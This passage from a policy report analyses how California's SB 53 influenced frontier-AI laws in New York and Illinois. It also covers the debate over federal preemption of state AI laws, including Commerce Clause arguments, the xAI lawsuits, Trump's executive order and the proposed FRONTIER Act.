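The evidence for a de jure effect, in which other states adopt similar laws, is stronger. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so New York did not get the idea of regulating frontier developers from the finished Californian law. California influenced the act later. Governor Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, as MultiState had predicted.

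The two laws now share a basic design: large developers must publish a framework and are held responsible for following it. Both legislatures considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. CSIS reports that the first version of the RAISE Act included this requirement and met fierce opposition, while California added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but not to use them.

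New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in several ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and it lacks California's whistleblower protections. It also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027, so nothing companies did in 2026 was required by it.

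Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. It resembles California's and New York's laws but also requires outside evaluation. California had rejected that requirement twice, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and when the legislature cut it from SB 53. Michigan's HB 4668 would also require outside evaluation, while Massachusetts' S. 2630 follows the compromise California reached in SB 53. Both bills were at an early stage when CSIS completed its analysis in June 2026. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

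| Law or bill | Status | Outside evaluation | Whistleblower protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose whether used | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Disclose whether used | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved 2026 | Required | Yes |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending in June 2026 | Required | Yes |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Pending in June 2026 | Disclose whether used | Yes |

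*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others, gives California more credit than CSIS does, stating that SB 53 "has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois". Singer, the lead writer, had helped write the expert report behind SB 53, and another contributor now works at the office that receives incident reports under the law. Both know the law well but are not detached observers of its influence. The order of events supports the report's claim for New York's final text but not for its original bill. Illinois's framework resembles SB 53 closely enough to make borrowing likely, but the state could have taken the shared elements from New York, Anthropic's proposal or the EU.

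California may have supplied much of the template, but companies could end up following Illinois's rule on outside evaluation nationwide. A developer that hires outside evaluators to satisfy Illinois will probably have them examine the same model it offers everywhere, so Californians would benefit from a safeguard their own legislature removed.

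## Does California's influence justify overriding state AI laws?

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 cited California's national reach mainly as a reason for Newsom to veto the bill, but a year later it had become an argument for Congress to override state AI laws. The first attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on those laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Several Republican supporters of the moratorium had argued that Congress should not let a few large Democratic states decide the country's AI policy, as Fu and Phillips-Robins noted.

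### Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks and Trump

Andreessen Horowitz turned the complaint into a constitutional argument in September 2025. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by two of the firm's staff (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), argued that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. The paper warned that a large state could otherwise determine "the kinds of products that are offered nationally". It listed Texas and Florida as well as California and New York.

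Their California example was AB 1018, a proposal to make developers test their systems for discriminatory effects and undergo outside audits. Nothing in the bill limited it to California, which they took to suggest "an intent to set de facto national standards". Their New York example was the original version of the RAISE Act.

The same month, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", which presents a choice between Congress and a single state. President Trump framed the choice differently in November, demanding "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

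David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made both arguments in one post on 8 December. He warned of 50 regimes "often in contradiction with each other". MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media-monitoring site, reported that he also told Republicans that red states' efforts to protect conservatives from biased AI would achieve little while "Blue States like California have the most market power". Some of the Republicans he was addressing, including Florida's governor Ron DeSantis, wanted to keep their own power to regulate.

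Three days later, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its opening complaints are that state laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and sometimes regulate beyond state borders. The only state it names is Colorado, for its law against algorithmic discrimination. It does not mention California or New York, or claim that one state dictates to the rest.

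### Fifty rulebooks or one?

If every company followed California's rule nationwide and no other state added its own, companies would have a single standard instead of a patchwork. The remaining objection would be that people in Texas would live with the downsides of a rule made by California legislators, whom they cannot vote for. That is a serious objection on democratic grounds, but it is separate from the burden of following many sets of rules.

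Both complaints can be true when state rules differ and each one reaches nationwide. From January 2027, for example, a developer can meet both New York's and California's deadlines for reporting safety incidents by meeting New York's shorter one. If it also hires outside evaluators to satisfy Illinois, it is following the strictest state on each point, but the patchwork still means it has to file some duplicate reports, deal with several regulators and pay for a good deal of lawyers' time.

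Contradictory state laws are worse. If one state required chatbots to refuse medical questions and another forbade them to refuse, a company that can filter answers by location would obey each rule in its own state, and neither state would set the rules for the other. Without such filtering, the company would have to leave one market, probably the smaller, and California's size would then matter in the way Sacks feared.

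There is little evidence of such contradictions. Sacks cited more than a thousand state bills, but most were only proposals. He also cited attempts by California, Colorado and Illinois to penalise algorithmic discrimination, but these all have the same aim. Fu and Phillips-Robins reported that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other sexual imagery made without consent, 17 dealt with political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study AI.

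California's legislature accepts a version of the patchwork argument within the state. SB 53 overrides any city or county ordinance adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Pork and the dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this that states may not unduly burden that commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It most clearly forbids states to favour their own businesses over out-of-state ones. Few AI bills do that, so Perault and Ramaswamy relied instead on the principles that a state may not excessively burden interstate commerce and may not regulate conduct wholly outside its borders.

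The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork in the state if farmers kept the breeding pigs in pens too small to turn around in. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from elsewhere, so the producers argued that the law in practice controlled farming in other states, and that this California effect violated the Constitution. All nine justices declined to adopt a general rule against state laws with such effects.

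The justices divided over a second question, called Pike balancing after a 1970 case. Under this test, a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Proposition 12 survived by five votes to four. Only four justices found the burden insufficient, not a majority as Perault and Ramaswamy wrote. Amy Coney Barrett thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but she cast the fifth vote against them because she did not believe judges could weigh it against a moral benefit. *Ross* therefore protects state laws less securely than Perault and Ramaswamy suggest.

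Perault and Ramaswamy argued that AI companies lack the choices pork farmers had. A farmer can stop selling to California, keep a separate herd for that market or charge more. The developer of an open-source model cannot control where people use it. Many AI products are free, so there is no price to raise. An audit or a safety report covers the whole model, so a company cannot produce one for California alone.

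These points apply most strongly to a law that would stop a small developer from releasing an open model, and much less to SB 53. Its costliest duties fall only on large developers, and the main one is to publish a document. These companies can also raise the prices of their subscriptions and business services. The only cost estimate Perault and Ramaswamy gave for any of the bills was that AB 1018 might cost California's own local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which does not measure a burden on other states.

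Some courts still enforce the rule against states regulating conduct outside their borders. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices, which applied to sales between manufacturers and wholesalers in other states if a Minnesotan eventually received the drug. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2023) had already blocked the law, seven months after *Ross*. An AI law that directly controlled transactions between two companies outside California could fail for the same reason. That differs from a company choosing to apply a Californian rule everywhere because it is cheaper.

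### The Colorado and Minnesota cases

A lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to testing the argument on an AI law. The Act would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, housing and lending to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI filed the suit on 9 April 2026. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI claimed, among other things, that the Act regulated commerce outside the state because it covered any system affecting a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place.

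The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, but its complaint rested on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The department thus pursued the order's objection about ideology and left the one about interstate commerce to xAI.

No judge ruled on either claim. At the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, a magistrate judge suspended the deadlines and shielded companies from penalties until the court ruled on a future motion from xAI (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from a privacy group that opposes preemption,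 notes that the change may make some or all of the claims moot.

The rulings in a Minnesota case don't help predict how a court would treat SB 53 under the Commerce Clause, because xAI challenged the state's ban on tools that generate fake nude images only on free-speech grounds, under the First Amendment. The trial judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and did not assess the merits (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). An appeals court then blocked it temporarily (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

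### The Carnegie test

Congress can override a constitutional state law, so the policy question remains even if the legal challenge fails. Fu and Phillips-Robins examined cases in which Congress had done this to restrain a single state. They concluded that it makes sense only if the state's rule is an outlier, is substantively flawed, and has a real prospect of becoming the de facto national standard.

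Their clearest example is a 2014 Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food. Most experts thought the foods posed no additional risk, and many believed the labels would confuse shoppers. When the law took effect in 2016, no other state had such a requirement in force. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a far weaker federal standard that replaced it.

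The food company General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide because labelling them only for Vermont, a state of about 650,000 people, would cost too much. A small state can evidently produce a de facto effect when separate versions are expensive, so market size is not the only source of a state's influence. This supports part of the case against California.

Colorado's AI Act arguably met the first two conditions. No other state had passed such broad duties for developers, and Polis had reservations about the law even as he signed it. But Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Texas narrowed its own before passing it, so Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that the Act did not meet the third. Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect. Federal pressure may have contributed, although Polis had been pushing for changes long before the lawsuit.

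Fu and Phillips-Robins described the third condition as a de facto standard, but for Colorado they mostly checked whether other states were copying the law, which is a de jure effect. They could therefore have missed a de facto effect, because a developer could have changed its product everywhere to satisfy Colorado's law even if no other state copied it.

They published on 9 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so their finding that no state was about to set national policy does not cover the law in its final form. SB 53 does well on the third condition, because the published frameworks are available to everyone and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Those laws also make California less of an outlier. On the second condition, critics disagree about the law's flaw. Some object to compelled disclosure and paperwork, while the Midas Project complained that the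 law requires too little. Experts agreed much more broadly that Vermont's law was a mistake.

Fu and Phillips-Robins did favour some federal action on frontier models. They thought transparency rules might be a good place to start, because model development is a national industry and federal agencies can more easily recruit experts on threats such as biological weapons. These reasons do not depend on California's influence.

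### The order's results

Trump's order could not repeal any state law, so it told federal agencies to look for other ways to counter them. On 9 January 2026, the attorney general created an AI Litigation Task Force in a memo to staff (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). Its sole job under the order is to challenge state AI laws. The department has backed xAI in a case in Colorado and, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), in another in Minnesota. xAI had started both cases, and neither concerns a Californian law. When the department entered the Colorado case, Axios asked whether the suit was part of the order's programme, and the department did not answer (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

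Two other parts of the order are more relevant to SB 53. One directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The other directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. States whose laws Commerce judged "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money.

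The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, had instructions to explain when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. In July 2026 it sought comments on a draft statement that used Colorado's AI Act as its example, though Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had overridden state AI laws.

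### From a moratorium to a federal floor

The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws without replacing them with a federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress rarely does this. They added that, under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private companies involved. Later proposals increasingly included federal rules to replace the state laws.

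On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* summarises its seven priorities. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

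Readers disagreed about what the draft would override. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that it could preempt all three state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave New York's and Illinois's laws in place. A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed two other targets, California's law on training data summaries and part of its watermarking law.

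The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause targets. States would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI, protections for minors and control over government purchasing.

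In exchange, the federal rules would be much stricter than California's. Large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their models continuously. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power SB 53 gives no California official.

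Overriding California's law would therefore increase regulation under this bill and reduce it under the moratorium. In a release from his office, Obernolte still justified the override as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill still in committee. It will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Democrats take control of the House that month, and Trahan has already moved the proposal towards them. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Industry groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association want a single rulebook instead, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. A federal floor would guarantee minimum protection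 in states without AI laws. But California could still go further, and companies might still apply its stricter rule nationwide, so the floor would do little for anyone who objects to California's influence itself.

The state laws already offer companies a limited way to follow one federal rule. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow that federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it does. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks SB 53. The clause does not cover the duty to publish a framework. New York's and Illinois's laws also accept equivalent federal standards.

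Under such a clause, a state can reduce duplication without giving up its law, but someone has to decide which standards are equivalent. If one law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and another covers more kinds of incident, it is not obvious which protects people better. California gives that decision to its own agency. Under a federal floor, a federal agency or a court would probably make it.
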